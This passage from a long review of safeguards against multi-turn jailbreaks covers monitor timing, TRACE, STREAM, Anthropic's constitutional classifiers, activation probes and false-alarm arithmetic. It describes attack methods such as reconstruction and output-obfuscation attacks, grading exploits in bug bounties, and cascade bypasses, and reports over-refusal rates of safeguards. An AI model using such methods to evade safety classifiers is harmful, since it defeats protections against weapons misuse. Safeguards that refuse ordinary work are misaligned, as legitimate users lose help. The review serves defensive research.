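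The correction can't help the two monitors that read the history but rate only the agent's messages, and even they started flagging too early in about half of the runs. Counting first flags up to four messages before the window as well timed raised the well-timed share by 14 to 27 percentage points across five monitors. The researchers also read 21 of the early flags. Many fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in one case nothing harmful had happened at all. So the early flags mostly had some basis, but an innocent user might have taken the same preparatory steps.

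The timing figures are also somewhat optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose each monitor's best threshold on the same runs they used for scoring. When they fixed the threshold on separate harmless runs, the share of first flags inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average for the Gemma monitors.

#### When the model was about to refuse

A monitor may also step in when the model doesn't need help. To test this, Pramod and colleagues made three copies of each of 548 harmful runs, keeping each copy the same up to a chosen point and then having the agent refuse. In one of the three copies, the agent refuses at the point where it would first have committed to something harmful, so it never does any harm.

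The researchers count any flag on this copy as a false positive. On most of the ten models tested, monitors that judge the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these runs, far above the 10% cap for ordinary harmless runs. The full-history monitor that judges the purpose of the requests usually rated the refusal itself between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10.

Whether these flags are errors depends on what the monitor is for. An operator looking for accounts to investigate would want them, because the user in these runs is still an attacker. If the aim is only to prevent harm, the interruption is unnecessary. An operator who counts every blocked conversation as a prevented attack will overestimate how much the monitor helps, because the model would have refused some of those requests anyway.

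#### How firm are the labels?

All these results depend on where the window begins. For the decomposition runs, the language model Claude Opus 5 chose that point. When a second model labelled 40 runs independently, the two picked the same message in 67.5% of them. The window in a typical decomposition run is only ten messages long, so moving its start by a few messages can turn a well-timed flag into an early one. In the worked example, a monitor that flagged the phishing email at message 14 would get no credit, although many people would already consider the draft harmful.

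The runs are also synthetic. Gemma 4 wrote every message from the agent and simulated every tool's output, so the monitors in the table read text from their own model. Pramod and colleagues repeated the main tests with other models as monitors to check for this, but those models still read Gemma's text. Real agents might state their intentions less clearly, which would make the right moment harder to identify. Several monitors combined good detection with poor timing, and this finding does not depend on any one label, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

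### Responses short of a block

Timing matters so much partly because TurnGate and the Oxford monitors can only stop a conversation or let it continue. A system with a milder option can respond to weak evidence without ending the conversation with a user who may be innocent. Shen and colleagues mention clarifying questions, safe alternatives and removing only the dangerous part of an answer as possible extensions.

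*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains the protected model itself to choose between three responses. Before every answer, the model writes an assessment hidden from the user. It first lists signs of manipulation from a set of eleven, such as gradual escalation or an appeal to authority. It then makes the best case for a harmless reading of the conversation and the best case for a hostile one. It rates the plausibility of each reading independently from 1 to 10, so both readings of an ambiguous conversation can get moderate ratings. This is meant to keep the model from settling on one reading and then looking for reasons to support it.

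Next, the model gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. At 1 or 2 it answers normally, even if the subject is sensitive. At 3 it answers with caution, and at 4 or 5 it declines. The choice between 3 and 4 depends on the current question. If a natural, helpful answer would itself contain harmful material, the score is at least 4. If the conversation is heading towards harm but the current question has a harmless answer, the score is 3 and the model gives general information without practical details.

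The middle option would help with only some turns of the bank example. When the user asks why customers take a warning seriously, the model can explain it in general terms even if the conversation looks suspicious. But if the user asks for a shorter, more urgent email, the model can only help by writing it, so it has to decide whether to trust the user, much as a monitor with two options would.

For training, Miah and colleagues generated 4,000 attack conversations with five automated methods. They added 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects, many of which moved step by step towards the sensitive question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assessments that Llama 3.1 8B learned to produce. In a second stage, reinforcement learning penalised a risk score one point too low twice as heavily as a score one point too high. It penalised refusing a turn that called for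 caution as heavily as answering it with harmful content.

They tested the model on 120 harmful goals, using seven attack methods. The average attack success rate was 14.5%, compared with 74.9% for the undefended model and 31.4% for STAIR, the best of the other defences. After the first training stage alone, the rate was 29.0%, so the second stage halved it. The full training had nearly the same effect on Qwen3 8B, where the average fell from 77.0% to 13.8%.

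Two of the seven attack methods were not used in training. One succeeded on 20.0% of goals with TRACE and 24.2% with STAIR. The other succeeded on 19.2% with TRACE and 20.0% with STAIR, a difference of one goal out of 120. TRACE's lead over STAIR was much smaller on these unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, but TRACE still cut the success rates of both unfamiliar attacks by more than half compared with no defence. STAIR did better against Crescendo, which succeeded 10.0% of the time with STAIR and 14.2% with TRACE.

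The two defences differed more in how they treated harmless requests. On the 2,077 sensitive but harmless prompts in the PHTest collection, TRACE complied fully with 93.0%, the undefended model with 93.2% and STAIR with only 44.1%. On XSTest the figures were 93.6% for TRACE, 92.8% for the undefended model and 62.0% for STAIR. Both collections consist of single messages, so these figures don't measure how TRACE treats a nurse or a security engineer who asks ten increasingly detailed questions.

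During attacks, the model allowed 97% of first turns and declined 76% of seventh turns, so it became stricter as evidence built up. Shen and colleagues measured whether TurnGate declined before the decisive answer, but Miah and colleagues did not measure this for their model. Their main comparison is also between complete defences, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from the cautious option rather than the written assessment or the training data.

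Generating the assessment first delays the answer to the user. The assessment averaged 251 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 during attacks. Training TRACE also requires access to the protected model.

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, propose STREAM, a defence that works without such access. A separate model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the conversation and, if it flags a likely attack, attaches a warning to the user's message. The protected model still determines the response, as in the medical chatbot test described earlier. The researchers trained the small model on 2,177 conversations in which people had labelled every turn for harmful intent and severity.

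With GPT-4.1 as the protected model, STREAM lowered the average success rate of three attack methods from 83.3% to 40.7%. Crescendo's success rate fell from 88% to 18%, but X-Teaming's, the highest of the three, fell only from 100% to 90%. Kuo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a judge model gave the answer the worst of ten harmfulness ratings, so they counted somewhat less harmful answers as successful defences.

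A warning is milder than a block, but a mistaken warning can still make the model's answers worse. GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 91.3% to 87.2% with STREAM. Kuo and colleagues did not report how often the small model issued warnings in harmless conversations. Another protected model did better at mathematics with STREAM, and they suggested that the added text sometimes contained useful steps towards the solution. If they are right, the small model attached warnings to ordinary mathematics problems.

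## Does it help to judge the answer together with the conversation?

TurnGate checks the model's draft answer together with the conversation. It is simpler to check the prompt with one filter and the answer with another, but an attack can get through even when each filter judges its own text correctly. Suppose a user sends a numbered list with a question about it, and the model replies "the second and the fifth". An output filter that reads only the reply has no harmful text to detect, and an input filter that reads only the prompt can't predict which items the model will pick. The same thing happens when a prompt sets up a code in which ordinary words stand for something else, because the answer looks ordinary without the prompt.

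An exchange classifier assesses the answer together with the conversation. The best-documented example comes from Anthropic, which published a system with two separate filters in 2025 and replaced them after further testing revealed attacks that they missed by working separately. Anthropic's results suggest that assessing the conversation and answer together works better, but there were so few serious failures that chance could explain much of the difference.

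### Two filters trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put an input classifier and an output classifier around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They particularly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks. They reasoned that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need reliable answers to nearly every question, so a jailbreak that always works is far more dangerous than an occasional leak.

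The "constitution" in the name is a list of plain-language rules that sorts subjects into forbidden and permitted. The version for chemical weapons forbids purifying restricted chemicals but permits school chemistry and the properties of household products. A language model without safety training writes requests for each category, then answers to them, and another model removes any accidental refusals. Software produces more examples by translating these, rewording them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. For the prototype, an automated attacker added further examples, some spread over several turns. To cover a new threat, the developer can change the rules and generate new data without waiting to collect real attacks.

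Including data generated from the permitted categories improved robustness by more than 40%. This is probably because a classifier that can't distinguish homework from weapons work needs a high threshold to avoid blocking harmless users, and at that threshold it misses attacks.

After every token, the output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the software stops the answer once a score crosses the threshold. This lets users read an answer while the model is writing it, but the classifier may react too late. In a test with 10,000 attack outputs, the system blocked 96.7%. In 1.17% of the attempts, however, a judge model found that the user would have received harmful information before the classifier stopped the answer.

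#### The bounty and the public demo

For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. Each had to find a single strategy that would get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. One language model wrote the checklist for measuring detail, and another applied it. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six.

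The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusing that many requests makes a system much easier to defend, so the bounty is weak evidence about a system people would want to use.

In many of the best reports, participants exploited the grading. They reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, or got very long answers that happened to contain enough items on the checklist. In one report that seemed to have answered everything, a software fault had let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer.

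On a sample of prompts from the bounty, the attack success rate was about 14% with the model's own safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The input classifier therefore stopped most of these attacks, and the output classifier stopped most of the rest.

A later version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-made attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on Claude.ai. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's announcement, and amounts to only 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled.

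The classifiers would have affected people who work in chemistry more. Their false-positive rate was 26% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions, compared with 1.5% on easier chemistry questions from MMLU. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, the model refused 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on the specialised questions, which suggests that the small ones couldn't interpret the chemistry well enough.

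In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a model guarded by classifiers for a week. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could have updated them or investigated users who kept triggering them.

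### Reading both sides at once

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei and their colleagues at Anthropic describe two types of attack, exposed by further testing, that exploited the separation between the filters. A reconstruction attack scatters the pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text and relies on the model to put them together. An output obfuscation attack gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that it can't be understood without the prompt.

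Both types of attack make the model less capable. Without any attack, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Under two attacks that combined scattering and disguise, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. An attacker who breaks through this way may therefore get a worse answer. But the gap between the two attacks' scores worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that attackers could find versions that do less damage to the answer.

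The exchange classifier first rates the prompt alone, then rates the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the prompt still in the classifier's input. Storing the intermediate results for the prompt avoids reprocessing it for each batch. The classifier can catch a reconstruction attack late, once the model has started to assemble the pieces, and it can read a coded answer alongside the text that set up the code.

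The researchers gave the existing input classifier the answer as well, without training a new classifier, and found that it worked. This makes the comparison with the older system fairly well controlled, but the older system used a smaller model to check the answers, while the exchange classifier used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku for everything and cost 50% more to run. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having a more capable model read the answers.

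Paid attackers tested both systems with eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack obtained answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the exchange classifier had slightly less than half as many per query.

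Two cases are very few, though. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the queries in this comparison, so if both systems were equally vulnerable, it would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although the researchers argue that the classifier matters far more than the model behind it.

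Attacks on the exchange classifier also seem to take longer to find. Four attacks got the older system to answer all eight questions, and their finders reported an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack did the same against the exchange classifier, and its finder estimated that it took 100 hours.

### Screening everything cheaply first

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-heavy classifier on all of them is wasteful. A cascade first runs a classifier that uses less compute, then passes only the exchanges it flags to the heavier one. A flag at this stage triggers a second check rather than a refusal, so the first classifier can flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users.

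In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second, used about a third of the compute, and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the first check uses 1 unit of compute and the second uses 3, then 1,000 exchanges use 1,000 + 100 × 3 = 1,300 units, compared with 3,000 for running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of the 1,300 units, which matches the published share.

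The whole system needed 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. A newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software accounted for a factor of three, and the cascade accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

The weakness of a cascade is that an attack missed at the first stage never reaches the second. In a made-up example, if the first classifier flags 98% of attacks and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%, fewer than the 95% the second would catch if it checked all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks recorded in internal tests. Attackers then found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of these attacks obtained detailed answers to all eight questions.

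According to a footnote in the paper, however, expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme counts only what its participants find in the time they choose to spend, and people with more skill or better tools can do much better.

### How the probe learns to ignore a harmless opening

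The final version replaces the first classifier with a probe, which reads activations that the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

At each token *t*, the probe multiplies the activations *ψ*ₜ by a list of learned weights *W* and adds a constant *b*. The result is a score, or logit, which is above zero when the probe considers harm more likely than not. A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so during training the researchers averaged the scores over the last *M* tokens:

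*z̄*ₜ = (1/*M*) × Σ (*W*ᵀ*ψ*ₜ₋ₖ + *b*), summed from *k* = 0 to *M* − 1

An *M* of 16 worked best. In use, the software keeps a running average weighted towards recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

Training the probe to score the beginning of an exchange is harder. The training data has one label per exchange, *y* = 1 for harmful and *y* = 0 for harmless, but the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges open with the same innocent question about chemistry and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, even though that opening is harmless in both.

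The researchers solved this by giving each position a different weight in the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

*L* = Σ *w*ₜ × BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), with *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*)

Here σ converts a score into a probability, and BCE is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. Both sums run over all positions with a full window of *M* tokens. The weights *w*ₜ add up to 1 and are largest at the positions where the probe assigns the highest probability of harm. The constant *τ*, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on those positions.

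The table shows the effect on two invented exchanges with four positions each. The scores are the same, but the labels differ.

| Exchange | Smoothed scores | Loss with equal weights | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, after a harmless opening | −4, −4, −4, 3 | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless, with a false alarm at the end | −4, −4, −4, 3 | 0.78 | 3.04 |

In the first exchange, the probe's score stayed low during the opening and rose once the harm appeared, which is what an operator would want. Equal weights would penalise the probe heavily for the first three positions, while the weighted loss barely counts them. In the second exchange, the weighted loss penalises the false alarm about four times as heavily as equal weights would. This suits practical use, where a single flag can stop everything that follows.

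The probe can't avoid the penalty by giving low scores at every position. The weights always add up to 1, so a harmful exchange with a score of −4 at all four positions would have a loss of about 4. To reduce that loss, the probe has to give at least one position a higher score.

Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers whose work they had not used for training. A probe that read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. The smoothing and the weighting each helped, and they worked better together. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, and nobody had designed the recorded attacks to fool a probe.

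Adding the scores of the probe and the small external classifier worked better than using either alone or a pair of external classifiers. The researchers chose the weights that performed best on the test set itself, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is, but equal weights worked nearly as well. The probe and the classifier seem to pick up different signals, since they ranked the attacks less similarly than two external classifiers did, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data.

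### The final system and its numbers

In the finished system, the probe monitors every exchange. When its score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the software combines the two scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. If the classifier gives 1 instead, the final score is 1.55. So the classifier's score can outweigh the probe's, but only if it is large enough, because the probe's score carries more than half the weight.

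The table compares the four systems. Compute is relative to the older pair of classifiers.

| System | Protected model | Compute (%) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
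| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

The saving in compute is the best-supported result. The final system passes about 5.5% of traffic to its second stage and needs roughly a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4 traffic would add about 1% to compute.

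The refusal rate is also low, at 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. Anthropic measured it over a month in a "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which normally means a system records its decisions without acting on them. Anthropic's summary describes the rate as refusals of harmless queries, down 87% from the first system. But the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, so some of those may have been real attacks.

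The 87% drop compares 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which was the increase that a different set of classifiers caused in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Compared with the older pair in the table, the drop is about 32%. The final system also refused somewhat more traffic than the two intermediate ones, but the rates come from different periods and models, so small differences between them may mean little.

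#### How strong is the robustness claim?

The final system had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, a rate 73% lower than the older system's. Together the two systems had 14 vulnerabilities, and the final one received about 22% of their combined queries. If both were equally vulnerable, the final system would be expected to have about three, but it would have one or none about 15% of the time by chance. The lower rate is encouraging, but we can't rule out that the final system is no harder to break than the older one.

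Pooling the three newer systems, which all judge the answer in context, gives stronger evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as vulnerable as the older pair, they would have had 8 or fewer of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4.5% of the time. But this calculation treats each discovery as independent, and one skilled participant may have found several. The pooled comparison also can't separate the effect of reading both sides from improvements in the underlying classifiers.

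The bounty's rules also changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their grading checklists, which should have helped the attackers. It also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The new rewards may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that answered six or seven questions, which still count as high-risk vulnerabilities. Using the model no longer consumed credits, so participants could send more queries for the same amount of thought, and that alone could lower the number of vulnerabilities per query.

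The researchers counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. Even the number of queries therefore depends partly on how readily the classifier refuses.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding an attack that made it answer all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give, so it is a real obstacle for most people. But eight questions about weapons of mass destruction are a small sample of a narrow domain. Forbidden and permitted subjects are easier to separate there than in the earlier bank example, where the same email could be a training exercise or a fraud. The published counts also don't separate the types of attack, so readers can't tell whether the improvement came from stopping escalation, role play or coded answers.

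Anthropic built the classifiers, chose the questions, set the rewards and graded the answers with its own models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* later appeared at ICLR 2026, but reviewers for machine-learning conferences don't normally repeat months of red-teaming. Independent tests of deployed models are therefore a better guide to how well such systems resist jailbreaks.

### Similar probes at Google

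Google DeepMind has tested a similar combination in a different domain. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes read only the user's input, so the results are relevant to probes and cascades but don't show whether including the answer helps.

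The main difficulty was long prompts. A simple probe scores every token and averages the results. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 5 each and every harmless token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 2, and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the same 50 tokens leave the average at −0.97, and the probe misses the attack.

One of Google's designs uses the highest token score instead of the average. Another averages the scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window average, which is close to Anthropic's smoothing. These designs handled long prompts better even though the researchers had trained them only on shorter ones. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

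Google's cascade also differs by using two thresholds. It uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. In one configuration, the cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error rates were very uncertain, but two developers have now found that a probe and a language model work well together. Google has since deployed such probes.

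Kramár and colleagues at Google are more cautious about robustness. They report that multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks remained only partly solved, and that their methods did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Their results may differ from Anthropic's because requests for attack code resemble ordinary security work much more than weapon questions resemble school chemistry. Another possible reason is that Anthropic's system reads the model's answer and Google's does not.

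### A signal from the model's gradients

Activations are not the only internal signal. A gradient measures how a small change to each of a model's parameters would change its output. GradSafe, a detection method from 2024, adds a word of agreement such as "Sure" to the user's text and calculates the gradient for that word. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so the method compares each new gradient with a stored average from known harmful requests:

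*S*(*x*) = cos(∇*L*(*x* + "Sure"), *g*(unsafe))

The loss *L* measures how unlikely the model is to produce the word of agreement after the text *x*. The method uses only the parameters where harmful and harmless requests differ most. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues' detector adapts this method to conversations. It slides a window over the user's messages, scores each window and keeps the highest score. The researchers tested it on 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people and 2,000 WildChat conversations with a similar spread of lengths. They also used the 149 successful automated Crescendo attacks. The table gives the AUROC.

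| Model and attacks | One message at a time | Three messages | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, written by people | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, successful Crescendo attacks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, written by people | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The best setting caught only 51% of the human-written attacks at a false-positive rate of 10%. In the easier comparison with machine-written chats, the three-message version had an AUROC of 0.98.

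The researchers think that longer windows did worse on Llama because harmless messages pull the gradient away from the harmful direction, much as long prompts dilute the average in Google's simplest probe. They tried to correct for this by subtracting a baseline for the context, removing directions typical of harmless text, and building the stored average from multi-turn attacks. None of these changes beat the plain three-message version. On Qwen the full history worked best, so dilution can't explain the results on both models, though all the Qwen scores were close to chance.

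The Crescendo results are stranger, because an AUROC of 0.31 means successful attacks usually got lower scores than ordinary chats. Conversation length may contribute. The detector keeps the highest score from any window, so a longer chat has more chances to produce a high score, and the Crescendo attacks averaged only about three user messages. But the full-history version, which calculates a single score per conversation, did just as badly.

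Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues think the content of the attacks matters more. The user's messages were polite and formal, while some of the ordinary chats were emotional or touched on sensitive subjects. The harmful material usually appeared in the model's answers, which this detector does not receive. The guard model Llama Guard 3 did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.15, when it received only the user's messages in windows of three. Both detectors might do better with the answers included, but the researchers did not test this.

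## What do false alarms cost?

Sheta and Masoudi's detector often rated ordinary chats as more suspicious than successful attacks. Such errors do more damage in real use than in a test, because most users of a chat service are not attempting an attack. Even a detector with a low false-positive rate can flag hundreds of innocent users for every attacker, and the people it wrongly flags tend to be those who work with sensitive subjects.

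### Rare attacks, many alarms

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 100 of which are attacks, and its detector catches 92 of the attacks (a recall of 92%). At a false-positive rate of 4%, it also flags about 40,000 harmless conversations, so roughly one flag in 436 is correct. At a rate of 0.05%, it raises about 500 false alarms, and roughly one flag in six is correct. Better recall would hardly improve these proportions, since a detector that caught every attack would add only eight true alarms.

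The share of attacks in the traffic is the base rate. With a base rate *b*, a recall *R* and a false-positive rate *F*,

precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

The table applies this formula to the same detector at three base rates.

| Attacks per million conversations | Precision at a 4% false-positive rate | Precision at a 0.05% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 95.8% | 99.9% |
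| 10,000 | 18.9% | 94.9% |
| 100 | 0.23% | 15.5% |

Most benchmarks resemble the first row. In *TRACE: An Evidence-Grounded Benchmark for Safety Evaluation of Large Reasoning Models*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts, 57% of them unsafe. (The benchmark shares only its name with the TRACE defence.) One of the most balanced models, PolyGuard, had a recall of 90.4%, a false-positive rate of 9.1% and a precision of 91.9%. If 100 in a million prompts were attacks, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce 90 true alarms and about 91,000 false ones, and precision would fall to 0.1%. By the same calculation, the precision of Hu and colleagues' two-stage classifier would fall from 95.9% to about 0.3%.

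Benchmarks contain a high share of attacks because they need many to measure recall reliably. But precision measured on such a benchmark is almost useless for predicting how many of an operator's alarms will be real.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. At the 4% false-alarm rate, the operator interrupts about 435 harmless conversations for each attack it catches, compared with about five at 0.05%. Either number might be acceptable if the attack could lead to a chemical weapon and each interrupted user loses one answer. It is harder to justify 435 interruptions to stop one phishing email that the attacker could have written by hand.

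### Every turn is another chance for an error

A monitor that checks a conversation after every message can make a mistake each time. If its false-positive rate per turn is *f* and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* turns is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* = 0.5%, a 20-turn conversation has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm, and ten such conversations have a 63% chance. To keep the rate for a 20-turn conversation at 0.5%, the operator would need a per-turn rate of about 0.025%. Anthropic's latest system refused 0.05% of queries. Even at that rate per message, a person who sends 1,000 messages has a 39% chance of an interruption.

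In practice, errors are probably not independent, because a conversation usually stays on one subject, and a subject that triggers one false alarm may well trigger another. Suppose a monitor makes no errors in 99% of harmless conversations but wrongly flags half the turns in the remaining 1%. Its average rate is still 0.5% per turn, but it flags about 1% of 20-turn conversations, instead of the 9.5% it would flag if errors were independent. However, it stops practically every conversation in that 1%, so if those are the conversations pharmacists have, the tool is useless to pharmacists.

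Each extra detector, like each extra turn, adds another chance of a false alarm. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied a stack of seven safeguards that included a perplexity-style filter, a guard model and two probes. The stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% expected from the behaviour of each safeguard alone. This may be because the safeguards run in sequence and some alter the text that later ones receive.

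No operator would accept a rate of 83%, and Alotaibi and Ahmed did not aim for one. They set the four safeguards with adjustable thresholds to block only 1% of a separate collection of 805 general instructions. The other three safeguards had no adjustable threshold, and one of them was a system prompt that encouraged the model to refuse. The harmless test prompts were also much closer to forbidden subjects than the general instructions were. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a threshold tuned on one harmless collection gave a different false-positive rate on another. One of their probes distinguished two harmless collections from each other better than it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones.

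### What the measured rates cover

OR-Bench and XSTest are meant to test for excessive refusals of harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A high false-positive rate on these prompts shows that a detector reacts to vocabulary, but it isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use, where such prompts are less common.

In *PGuard*, Alibaba's AAIG team (2026) tested detectors on both benchmarks and on two collections meant to represent ordinary use, Alpaca (general instructions) and WildChat (real chatbot logs). The PGuard detector works like a probe. The table shows the percentage of prompts each detector flagged.

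| Detector | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 12.88 | 7.71 | 0.43 | 13.02 |
| WildGuard | 1.07 | 8.64 | 0.62 | 5.47 |
| PolyGuard | 3.82 | 8.72 | 0.55 | 14.98 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 7.65 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 10.32 |
| GradSafe, on Llama 2 7B | 14.89 | 5.93 | 0.14 | 1.45 |
| PGuard, one version on Qwen3 8B | 10.06 | 2.18 | 0.24 | 7.43 |

Every detector in the table flagged fewer than 1% of the Alpaca prompts. Qwen3Guard flagged about one in 230 prompts on Alpaca but one in eight on WildChat, so an operator who relied on the Alpaca result could greatly underestimate how many prompts it would stop.

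Some of those WildChat flags may be correct, although the Alibaba team calls the traffic benign. People do ask chatbots for forbidden things, and Wu and colleagues used only the WildChat prompts that the collection's compilers had labelled safe. Unless the Alibaba team also removed unsafe prompts, its figures include some real detections. The team therefore has good reason to call these figures interception rates. It also counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, and an operator who counted it as safe would probably see fewer flags.

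*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rate for Llama Guard 3. Its system runs detectors on encrypted prompts, and its decisions matched those on plain text 99.7% of the time. Llama Guard 3 rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. These included 11 of 805 general instructions from AlpacaEval (1.37%) and 22 of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench (2.2%), so the overall rate depends on the mix.

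Two other detectors in the same test raised fewer false alarms. GradSafe rejected three of the 1,805 prompts, and JBShield, which compares the model's activations with stored patterns, rejected one. But Min and colleagues also sent 600 multi-turn attacks through each detector. Llama Guard 3 missed 98.5% of them, JBShield 99.2% and GradSafe 99.8%. JBShield didn't lower the attack success rate for any of the six types of attack in the study. A detector that flags nothing has no false positives, and these three flagged almost none of the multi-turn attacks.

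Wu and colleagues compared missed attacks with false blocks and found that developers had balanced the two very differently. Google's ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 wrongly blocked safe text much more often than they missed unsafe text. Llama Guard 3 8B, Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard had the opposite problem. PolyGuard was the best balanced on prompts, missing 9.6% of the unsafe ones and blocking 9.1% of the safe ones. YuFeng-XGuard was the best balanced on the protected models' final answers, missing 10.6% of the unsafe ones and blocking 14.8% of the safe ones.

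Most of the unsafe prompts in this benchmark came from a collection written for safety tests, while the safe ones came from ordinary chats. A guard model could partly distinguish them by style, without judging intent. The test is therefore probably easier than telling an attacker from a professional who works on the same subject.

### Why these rates don't form a ranking

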